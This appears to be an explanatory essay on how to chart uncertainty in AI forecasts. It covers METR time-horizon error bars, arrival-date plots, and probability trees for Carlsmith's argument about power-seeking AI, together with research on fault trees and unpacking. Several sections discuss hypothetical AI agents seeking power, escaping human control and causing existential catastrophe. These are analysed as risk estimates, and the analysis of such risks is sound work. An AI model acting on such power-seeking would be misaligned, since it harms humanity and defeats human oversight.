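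*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people used uncertainty displays to decide when to catch a bus. People who saw a dotplot with 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people whose display showed no uncertainty. Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw cumulative curves, which show the probability that the bus has arrived by each time, did nearly as well. Both displays worked better than text, which worked well or badly depending on which probability it gave.

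On this evidence, a designer can use dots to make the likely times easy to see, or a cumulative curve to show directly the chance of arrival by any deadline. The evidence is weaker for AI because bus passengers make the same decision repeatedly and can learn what a distribution means by using it, whereas most AI milestones happen only once.

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome drawn at random. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) found that people compared two or three quantities much more accurately with the animation, but that the animation made little difference for most questions about a single quantity. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) found that people using the animations needed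 less evidence to tell which of two trends had produced a set of data.

Animation would suit a comparison between two AI models that took the same test. If both score lower whenever the test has more hard tasks, their separate error bars make the gap between them look less certain than it is. An animation that recalculated both scores from the same random sample of tasks in each frame would show them rising and falling together.

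Animation shows small probabilities poorly. At 2.5 frames a second, an outcome with a 5% chance appears on average every eight seconds, while one with a 0.08% chance appears about every eight minutes. A viewer who watches 50 frames has a 36% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 2% probability (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

### How METR's graph measures progress

Many forecasts of AI progress start from METR's graph of time horizons, which compares AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates each point. It first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, then runs each AI model on every task six times. If a task takes a person time *t*, the fitted chance of success has the form

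P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives 50% when *t* = *h*. A horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can work by itself. AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

To find the error bars, METR recalculates the horizon many times from random samples of its tasks. The error bars for Claude Opus 4.5 cover the middle 95% of these recalculated values, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, around a main estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. One of the graph's main authors wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Error bars have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but they grow when a model can do nearly all the tasks, because few tasks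 are hard enough to test its limit.

This interval looks more lopsided on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. The main estimate for Opus 4.5 is 3 hours above the bottom of the interval and 15.6 hours below the top, and a linear axis shows those differences to scale. A logarithmic axis shows ratios instead, so the two sides look more alike, because the estimate is 2.7 times the bottom and the top is 4.2 times the estimate.

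Newer models are even harder to place. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026), gives the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had first reported about 14.5 hours and logged a correction to its fitting in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

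On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title is a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR also asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

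*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The news report says the original graph showed horizons doubling every four months, but that figure matches a later METR fit for the period after 2023, which Metavert gives as 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). A trend line needs a label with the years it covers, because the two rates soon lead to very different forecasts.

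### Errors that the band leaves out

METR's error bars mainly show how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. They leave out errors that affect the whole test, such as human times that are consistently too long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

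The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. But an error that grew with task length would change the slope, and METR cannot easily rule one out because it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January test suite and relied on estimates for the rest (METR 2026).

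The vertical axis can mislead even if the human time for every task is accurate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic axis.

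*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so a curve can distort the progress it is supposed to track. This is a serious problem for a graph whose axis is labelled "AI capability", but it matters less when the axis is labelled "length of software tasks, in human time", which is what METR measures.

A band calculated from test tasks can't include the gap between performance on those tasks and on ordinary work, though readers may still assume that the result applies to both. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on research tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google. Naam worked out the METR figures from other test scores, so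 part of the gap may come from that conversion. If horizons double every 129 days, a 33-fold gap equals about 21 months of progress, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

Extending the trend requires a further assumption about growth. Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wanted to know when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work. Growing from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. At 129 days each, they take 490 days, or about 16 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

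| Assumption | Months to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Horizon of 12 hours, doubling every 129 days | 16 |
| Starting horizon between 5.3 and 66 hours | 6 to 21 |
| Doubling time between 104 and 158 days | 13 to 20 |
| Starting horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 11 to 21 |
| Doubling every seven months, as in the 2025 paper | 27 |

The last row is outside all the ranges above it. A band based on the recent doubling time would exclude the long-run trend, and readers couldn't tell from looking at the band that someone had to choose between the two.

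In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but growth seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. A fan chart drawn in January would have looked badly out of date within two months, mainly because it was based on slower growth.

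Growth may also keep speeding up. The METR note says there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, in which case doublings must eventually come faster and faster. Suppose the next doubling takes 129 days and each one after that takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

129 × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) days.

Ten doublings would take 3.5 years with a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead takes *r* times as long as the one before, they would take 2.3 years when *r* is 0.9 and 5.6 years when it is 1.1. Forecasters have little data for estimating *r*. In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing a similar parameter can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

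The chart would be better with a separate line for each growth assumption, because a single band from 2028 to 2050 would hide that one assumption causes most of the spread. Each line would have the assumption's name beside it and a band around it for error in the data. The chart should also mark the level above which the measurements are unreliable. A note underneath can list what the bands leave out, such as errors in the human times and the gap between test tasks and real work.

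### Why an arrival date needs a different chart

A fan chart shows how large a quantity might be on a given date, but people who worry about AI often want to know when something will happen. For a quantity that can't fall, such as the longest time horizon that any model has reached, a designer can work out the answer from the fan. The chance of having reached 167 hours by a certain date is the share of that date's distribution at or above 167 hours. Calculating this chance for every date gives a cumulative curve.

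The edges of the fan also give dates. The upper edge of a 90% fan crosses 167 hours on the date by which the forecaster sees a 5% chance of reaching that level, and the lower edge crosses it on the date by which the chance is 95%. If progress might stall, the lower edge may never reach 167 hours, and the forecast then has no 95% date. For a quantity that can fall, this method understates the probability of having reached a level by a given date, because the quantity may have reached it earlier and dropped back.

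A fan chart doesn't work for an event that either happens or doesn't. LEAP's experts gave a median 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If a designer scored "no catastrophe" as 0 and "catastrophe" as 1, the 5th and 95th percentiles would both be 0, so the 90% band would be a flat line that doesn't show the risk.

A cumulative chart of LEAP's overall forecasts would show 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A label at the right-hand edge should mark the other 95% as "after 2100 or never", because the experts' figures don't separate the two. The designer should plot the three forecasts as separate points, since a smooth curve through them would show probabilities for the years between that the experts didn't give.

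A dotplot works better for an event that the forecaster considers fairly likely. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do all of a software company's programming by the end of 2040, and a 15% chance that it never will. With 20 dots, the whole forecast might look like this:

```
           ●
           ●
           ●          ●
           ●          ●                     ●          ●
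●          ●          ●          ●          ●          ●
●          ●          ●          ●          ●          ●
By 2030    2031–40    2041–50    2051–60    After 2060 Never
```

> Each dot is a **1 in 20** chance. The dots show one forecaster's judgment of when AI will first be able to do all of a software company's programming. Three of the 20 dots are under "Never".

Eight of the 20 dots are in the first two columns, which gives the 40%. If the designer left out the three "Never" dots, a reader would count eight out of 17 and get 47%. A cumulative curve of the same forecast has to level off at 85%, with the remaining 15% labelled "never". Extending it to 100% would wrongly show the event as certain to happen eventually.

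## Drawing a chain of events as a probability tree

A chart of arrival dates shows when something might happen but not how. A probability tree shows the steps in between, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B).

Each probability after the first must be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a football match will go ahead unless it rains. The chance that it rains and the match is cancelled is 50%, because rain makes cancellation certain. Multiplying the overall chance of rain by the overall chance of cancellation, which is also 50%, would wrongly give 25%.

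### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith drew up the best-known chain of this kind for AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers a future in which people build AI agents and lose control of them. The agents outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them carry those plans out.

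Carlsmith breaks this route to disaster into six premises about what will happen by 2070. In the table, an agent is "safe" if it wouldn't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it doesn't have to kill everyone.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running total | Main way it could be false |
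|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such agents are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | AI progress is too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems can do most of the work |
| 3. Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Training and testing remove most power-seeking |
| 4. Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller incidents make people act in time |
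| 5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People contain the damage |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The future under AI turns out to be a good one |

The total is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising this estimate to above 10%. He gave only a new total, so a designer can't redraw the tree to match it. Raising both of the 40% premises to 56% would bring the total to 10.1%, but so would many other changes. A changed view of how fast AI is advancing can't explain the whole increase, because even if the first premise were certain, the total would be only 7.9% (5.1% ÷ 0.65).

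In the November 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". This statement has no deadline and isn't limited to the route in the table, so it doesn't belong at the end of the six-step tree either. Anyone who draws the tree should label it as a 2021 estimate that Carlsmith has since raised.

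### How far the total can move

All six figures are rough judgments, and small changes to them have a large combined effect. Here is the total with each of the first five premises 10 percentage points lower and the last one 5 points lower, and then with the same changes upwards:

0.55 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7%

0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 12.7%

Few people could say confidently whether they believe a premise like the third at 40% or at 50%, yet the two totals differ by a factor of more than seven. When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into the chain, the totals spread even wider, from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

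A change of ten percentage points affects the total more on an unlikely branch than on a likely one. Raising a premise from 40% to 50% multiplies the total by 1.25, to 6.4%, while raising the second premise from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125, to 5.8%. A designer with room to explain only two of Carlsmith's branches should therefore choose the two at 40%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends replacing single figures like these with probability distributions. If every value within the ranges above is equally likely and errors in the premises are independent, about 90% of the totals fall between 3.2% and 7.5%. This range is much narrower than 1.7% to 12.7% because the forecaster is unlikely to be too low, or too high, on all six premises.

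### When one mistake affects several branches

The narrower range is right only if the errors are unrelated, but several of Carlsmith's premises depend on how hard AI agents are to control. If control turns out to be hard, the third, fourth and fifth premises all become more likely.

A simpler case shows the effect. Take two premises that each deserve a probability of 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and suppose that hard and easy are equally likely. Each premise on its own has a probability of 0.5. If the difficulty were a separate coin toss for each premise, the chance of both being true would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the difficulty is the same for both, so the chance is

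0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

The multiplication rule still works here if the second branch shows the probability of the second premise given that the first is true. The first premise turning out to be true is evidence that alignment is hard, and it raises the probability of "hard" from 50% to 80%. The second premise then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the probability of both premises is again 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. A forecaster who writes 0.5 on the second branch has not updated on the first premise. Carlsmith considers this a danger of long arguments, because it is hard to imagine fully how one's views would change if every earlier premise had come true.

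The mistake gets worse as the chain gets longer. With six premises of this kind, multiplying six probabilities of 0.5 gives 1.6%, while the correct answer is 13.1%. In Carlsmith's tree, suppose the six lower figures and the six higher ones are equally likely to be right. The lower figures multiply to 1.7% and the higher ones to 12.7%, so the average is 7.2%, compared with 5.1% from the central figures. Shared uncertainty therefore raises the average as well as widening the range.

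A designer can deal with this by moving the shared cause to the first fork. One half of the tree then shows the chain if alignment is hard and the other half if alignment is easy, each with its own probabilities. This doubles the size of the picture, but readers can see why the premises tend to be true or false together.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

The shape of a tree also influences the numbers people put on it. Engineers use a related diagram, the fault tree, to organise the ways a machine can fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 about a car that won't start.

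Some students saw a tree with six named causes, such as battery, fuel and ignition problems, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Other students saw the tree with three of the six causes missing. Both groups read that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities, then divided 100 failures among the branches on their tree.

People with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". One of the shorter trees left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Failures from those causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%. It only doubled, to around 16%, and the students assigned the remaining 31 points or so to the three causes they could see. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

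Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The experiment shows that the same person could give very different answers depending on which causes somebody else drew in the tree. It doesn't show which tree gave more accurate answers, because the benchmark came from other people's estimates rather than repair records.

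The problem is harder to detect in a tree about AI. Researchers can compare a shortened car tree with a full one because mechanics know most of the reasons cars don't start, but nobody has a full list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe or the ways people could prevent one.

#### Why naming the parts raises the total

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a more general account of such effects. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If *s* is support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

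*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Dividing an event into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to make people judge it more probable. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

Unpacking could change a forecast of AI catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has a support of 9, which gives catastrophe a judged probability of 10%. If a designer replaces the first description with three routes to catastrophe, each with a support of 0.6, the total support for catastrophe rises to 1.8 and its probability to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%, without any new evidence. If the designer also unpacks the safe outcomes and their support grows by the same factor,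 to 16.2, the probability returns to 10%.

Lumping possibilities together makes them seem less likely. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that when people judge one possibility out of many, they treat all the others as a single category, which weakens the apparent evidence for them. A tree with one vivid route to disaster and a single branch marked "everything else" therefore encourages readers to underestimate the probability of that branch.

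#### Attempts to reduce the effect

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the fault tree error. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The experiment found that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to can add to it.

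*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors, though they still moved too little probability to "other". This is more encouraging than the result for the mechanics, but neither study suggests that a designer can rely on experts to fill in what a diagram omits.

A more direct remedy is to ask people to list what belongs in the leftover category. In a small 2012 experiment, 32 men with experience planning searches assessed a fictional missing-person case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. The same method could make forecasters take "other routes to catastrophe" more seriously. But the higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because listing possibilities tends to raise estimates whether or not they were too low.

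### Whether long chains make a risk look too small

"Multiple stage fallacy" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for dividing an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and trusting the tiny product. Carlsmith accepts that the danger is real and describes three ways it could affect his own argument. Forecasters may fail to update on the earlier premises, as in the example with hard and easy alignment. They may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so that each extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also be true even if some premises are false.

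A forecaster's reluctance to give probabilities near 100% can keep the final probability low. A forecaster who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get a total above about 53% from six premises (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), or about 12% from twenty, whatever they believe about the conclusion. To reach 77% with six equally probable premises, they would have to give each one nearly 96%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, used three premises to reach 77% in a review of Carlsmith's argument. Soares thought even this was a little low, partly because his quick estimates probably didn't allow enough for the multiple stage fallacy. But he considered the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% too large for the method alone to explain, and concluded that they probably disagreed about AI itself.

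Another reviewer's figures support that reading. The forecaster Eli Lifland kept all six of Carlsmith's premises and reached 30%:

0.65 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30.

A chain of six steps therefore doesn't have to give a low probability. Most of the difference comes from two premises. Lifland gave 75% instead of 40% to safe agents being much harder to build, and 80% instead of 40% to the damage growing into a permanent loss of human power.

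Lifland still thought that the chain's framing could bias people towards low estimates. It leads them to consider how a catastrophe would happen, when it may be better to consider how the world could reach a lasting state in which nobody builds an AI system that could cause one. People who start from the first question tend to picture one AI system and ask whether it would take over, and they can easily forget how many organisations might build such systems. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

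Carlsmith agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important. But he objected to forecasting good outcomes more broadly, because that would require estimating many things outside his argument, such as the misuse of obedient AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted part of this but replied that even a forecast limited to obvious catastrophes requires some view of which states would be stable.

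Carlsmith defends the chain mainly by arguing that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. A forecaster who judges a catastrophe in one step may not notice that it requires, say, six events. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, someone with forecasting experience similarly said that people often overestimate the chance of dramatic events in geopolitics, and that checking each necessary step usually lowers their estimates.

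The same commenter warned that a list of routes to disaster can mislead in the other direction, because each route sounds fairly plausible and so the total seems high. A forecaster who never gives a route less than 2% will reach a total of at least 40% after listing 20 routes that can't happen together.

The worry about long lists of routes has better experimental support than the worry about multiplying successive steps. The fault tree and unpacking studies divided an event into alternatives, as a list of routes does, and didn't test whether people give too low a total when they multiply steps. But a chain also contains a list of alternatives, because every premise has a branch that leads away from the catastrophe. Carlsmith's tree has six of these branches and only one catastrophic ending. If support theory applies to people who look at the whole tree, naming six ways to avoid the catastrophe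 should make the catastrophe seem less likely.

### A map with many routes to disaster

An interactive map from 2026 has the opposite structure. A team led by Sean Herrington at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built it so that people with very different views could enter their estimates in the same tree.

The first split in the map is whether AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely. If it does, the next split is between danger that comes mainly from one AI system and danger that comes from several. The single-system branch then splits by whether the AI has a model of how its actions could lead to a catastrophe, and finally by whether it expects one. The scenarios at each split are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

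Any of these scenarios can end in catastrophe, so the user gives each one a second probability, for the chance of catastrophe if that scenario happens. The overall risk is the sum, over all the scenarios, of

P(scenario) × P(catastrophe if scenario).

The table shows the calculation with invented figures.

| Scenario | Share of futures | Chance of catastrophe in that scenario | Contribution to the total |
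|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make a catastrophe more likely | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Danger comes from several AI systems | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| One system, with no model of a catastrophe | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| One system that has a model but doesn't expect a catastrophe | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| One system that expects a catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| All scenarios | 100% | | 8.9% |

Exclusive branches prevent double counting, because a catastrophe that involves both several AI systems and a mistake belongs in only one row. They also put some limit on unpacking, since a user who makes one scenario more likely has to make another less likely. But this limit applies only to the shares of futures, so a user can still raise every figure in the third column after reading a frightening description of each scenario.

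The team may have experienced this effect. Its members wrote that before building the tree they hadn't thought much about powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems making disastrous mistakes, and that afterward they considered such mistakes significantly more likely. They may have overlooked a real danger, but support theory predicts the same change of mind either way.

A thicker line on the map means that a scenario takes up a larger share of futures, but people could misread it as meaning that the scenario is more dangerous. With the figures above, the scenario in which AI adds no danger would have the thickest line of any scenario in the table, although it contributes the least to the total. A designer who wants thickness to represent danger could use the last column of the table.

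Some early users criticised the choice of splits. One thought it mattered little whether an AI system has a model of catastrophe, and wanted questions about whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another wanted a branch for a treaty banning the most dangerous systems. The team conceded that a tree meant for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

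These objections show an advantage of Carlsmith's chain. A split is more useful when readers can imagine evidence that would change its probabilities. News about testing methods, or about how governments react to a serious AI accident, bears directly on one of his premises. It is harder to say what evidence would show whether the danger will come mainly from one system or from several.

The website lets users enter ranges and combine them in two ways, one that treats the errors as independent and one that takes the worst case. Neither is right when a single mistake affects several branches, but comparing them shows how much the result depends on how the errors are assumed to be related. The site also has ready-made trees for prominent people, with probabilities that an AI model estimated from their public statements. A designer shouldn't copy these into a chart of expert opinion, because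 the people named never gave those numbers.

### Counts instead of percentages

Most probability trees show percentages on their branches, but people understand them much better when they show counts. Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier (2015) tested this in *Effects of visualizing statistical information* with 259 German students aged 16 to 18. One of the two problems was on breast cancer screening, where about 1% of the women have cancer, 80% of those women test positive, and 9.6% of the women without cancer also test positive. The students had to work out the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

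With counts, the problem starts from 10,000 women. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.8%.

| What the students saw | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2% | 26% |
| Text with a tree or a table | 6% | 51% |

The figures combine the screening problem with one about school courses. Trees and two-by-two tables did about equally well, but a tree with percentages hardly helped the students. Familiarity can't explain this result, because they had learned at school to use trees with probabilities and had never seen trees with counts.

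Longer trees gave a similar result. In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, which added another test to the problem, students solved 54% of the problems when the tree showed counts and 7% when it showed percentages. Highlighting the two relevant branches of the count tree raised the score from 54% to 67%, the best result of any version. Highlighting is therefore a good way to guide readers through a crowded tree, and it avoids the fault tree problem because the other branches stay visible.

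The benefit may be smaller for a tree of AI risk. The students had to reason backwards from a test result to its cause, whereas someone looking at Carlsmith's tree mostly wants to know how likely the last branch is, which the designer can print. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) point out in *How general is the natural frequency effect?* that most research on counts has been about conditional questions like the one on screening. The end of a path instead shows a joint probability, the chance that all the steps happen.

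Readers do have conditional questions about AI, though. They might ask how worried to be if AI agents have already done a trillion dollars of damage. With counts, they can answer by comparing two numbers on the page, whereas with percentages they would have to pick out the last two premises and multiply their probabilities (0.4 × 0.95 = 38%).

Binder, Krauss and Wiesner (2020) note in *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* that a tree can show both counts at the forks and percentages on the branches. Here is Carlsmith's 2021 estimate drawn this way for 1,000 imagined futures. Each percentage is a share of the group one step earlier.

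```
1,000 futures
├─ 350 (35%)  AI agents not feasible by 2070
└─ 650 (65%)  AI agents feasible
   ├─ 130 (20%)  No strong incentives to build them
   └─ 520 (80%)  Strong incentives
      ├─ 312 (60%)  Safe agents not much harder to build
      └─ 208 (40%)  Safe agents much harder to build
         ├─ 73 (35%)  No $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking
         └─ 135 (65%)  Over $1 trillion of damage
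            ├─ 81 (60%)  No permanent loss of human power
            └─ 54 (40%)  Permanent loss of human power
               ├─ 3 (5%)  Not an existential catastrophe
               └─ 51 (95%)  Existential catastrophe
```

To answer the question about a trillion dollars of damage, a reader finds the 135 futures in which it happens and sees that 51 of them end in catastrophe. As with a grid of squares, the caption should say that nobody simulated these futures.

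### Rules for drawing the tree

**Every branch label should state its condition.** "Humanity loses power: 40%" looks like a forecast, but Carlsmith's overall figure for that event by this route is 5.4%. The label should read "40% of the futures with over $1 trillion of damage". If that doesn't fit, the designer can put "if all the steps above happen" beside the path.

The exits need equally careful labels. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of Carlsmith's argument with an interactive tree, describes the 13% of futures without strong incentives as ones in which people can build the agents but choose not to. Carlsmith mostly had in mind that other kinds of AI might do the work just as well. The summary also states that people "probably do" deploy safe agents in the 31% of futures where these aren't much harder to build. But the premise covers only the difficulty of building safe agents, and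 a careless company could still release an unsafe one.

**Other routes to catastrophe can have their own branch.** The 949 futures that leave Carlsmith's chain early aren't all safe. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by agents that somebody built out of scientific curiosity. That is 10 to 20 of the 1,000 futures, which the tree currently counts among the exits. A designer could move them to a branch marked "catastrophe by another route", with two or three examples. Before asking a forecaster for this number, it is worth asking them to list what the branch might contain, as well as overlooked ways to avoid a catastrophe.

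A probability tree should show a range for each branch and explain how the final range combines them. For the ranges used earlier, the end of the tree could be labeled "1.7% if every premise has its lowest probability, 12.7% if every premise has its highest". Unless the label makes clear that these figures aren't the ends of a 90% interval, readers will probably assume they are. An interval from random sampling needs a note on whether the errors were independent.

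**Designers should round the total, but not the steps.** Six rough judgments don't justify a figure as precise as 5.1376%, so "about 5%" is enough. Rounding at each step would introduce errors. If a designer rounded the running total to the nearest 10% after every premise, Carlsmith's chain would go from 70% to 60%, 20%, 10% and then 0%. Counts in a tree should still add up, so the tree above ends with 51 futures rather than 50.

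One way to check a tree's total is to divide the problem differently and compare the results. Carlsmith did this with three premises instead of six. He gave 65% to the agents being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%.

The two versions don't quite agree. Every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the shorter version's three. The shorter version also allows some extra futures, such as those without strong incentives, so its total should be at least 5.1%. The gap is tiny compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty, but a larger one would have meant that some of the estimates had to change. The check is weak because the same person made both sets of estimates and already knew the first answer. Estimates from someone who hasn't seen the original tree would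 be a better test.

Comparing a tree with a different breakdown of the risk can also show what the tree leaves out. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides all the catastrophes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) could cause into exhaustive groups. It estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, the risk of an AGI-related existential catastrophe is about 12% in total and about 6% from losing control of AI. Carlsmith's chain gives 7.9% if his agents are feasible by then, which is close to the 6% given that the two works define the technology differently. But he deliberately excluded the other routes, which make up about half of the total risk in the first work. His tree therefore needs a title such as "Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070", because "AI catastrophe" would include those routes too.

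## Presenting scenarios with and without probabilities

A probability tree shows how likely each step towards a catastrophe is, but a branch label has little room to explain how one step leads to the next. A scenario can explain this, because it describes a whole course of events that follows from stated assumptions. Its author can present it with or without a probability.

### What a scenario can show that a band cannot

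Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will either start improving itself and manage year-long software tasks by 2030, or stall at tasks that take a person about a week. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the central line of a fan chart falls somewhere between them, perhaps at two-month tasks, a result the forecaster doesn't expect at all. A quantile dotplot would show the two clusters, but not the reason for them.

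Central banks faced this problem in 2020, when the economic outlook depended on whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive in time. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gives this as an example of a forecast with more than one peak. It says that fan charts can't show such peaks or draw attention to a specific risk.

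Scenarios can also separate causes that lead to the same number. In the article's example, inflation can rise because households save less or because productivity grows more slowly than usual. These causes have similar effects on inflation but very different effects on economic growth. Similarly, a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe could come mostly from terrorists using an obedient AI to make a weapon, or mostly from AI systems escaping human control. Checks on who may use a model would help much more with the first danger than the second.

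### The Bank of England's three scenarios

In spring 2026, a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and nobody knew how long it would last. The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios for the following three years and called none of them a central projection.

| Scenario | Oil price per barrel | Knock-on effects on wages and prices | UK inflation |
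|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peaks at $108, ends at $72 | None | Peaks a little over 3.5%, ends a little below 2% |
| B | Peaks at $108, ends at $81 | Modest | Peaks a little over 3.5%, ends close to 2% |
| C | Peaks at $130, ends at $92 | Much stronger | Peaks at over 6%, ends around 2.5% |

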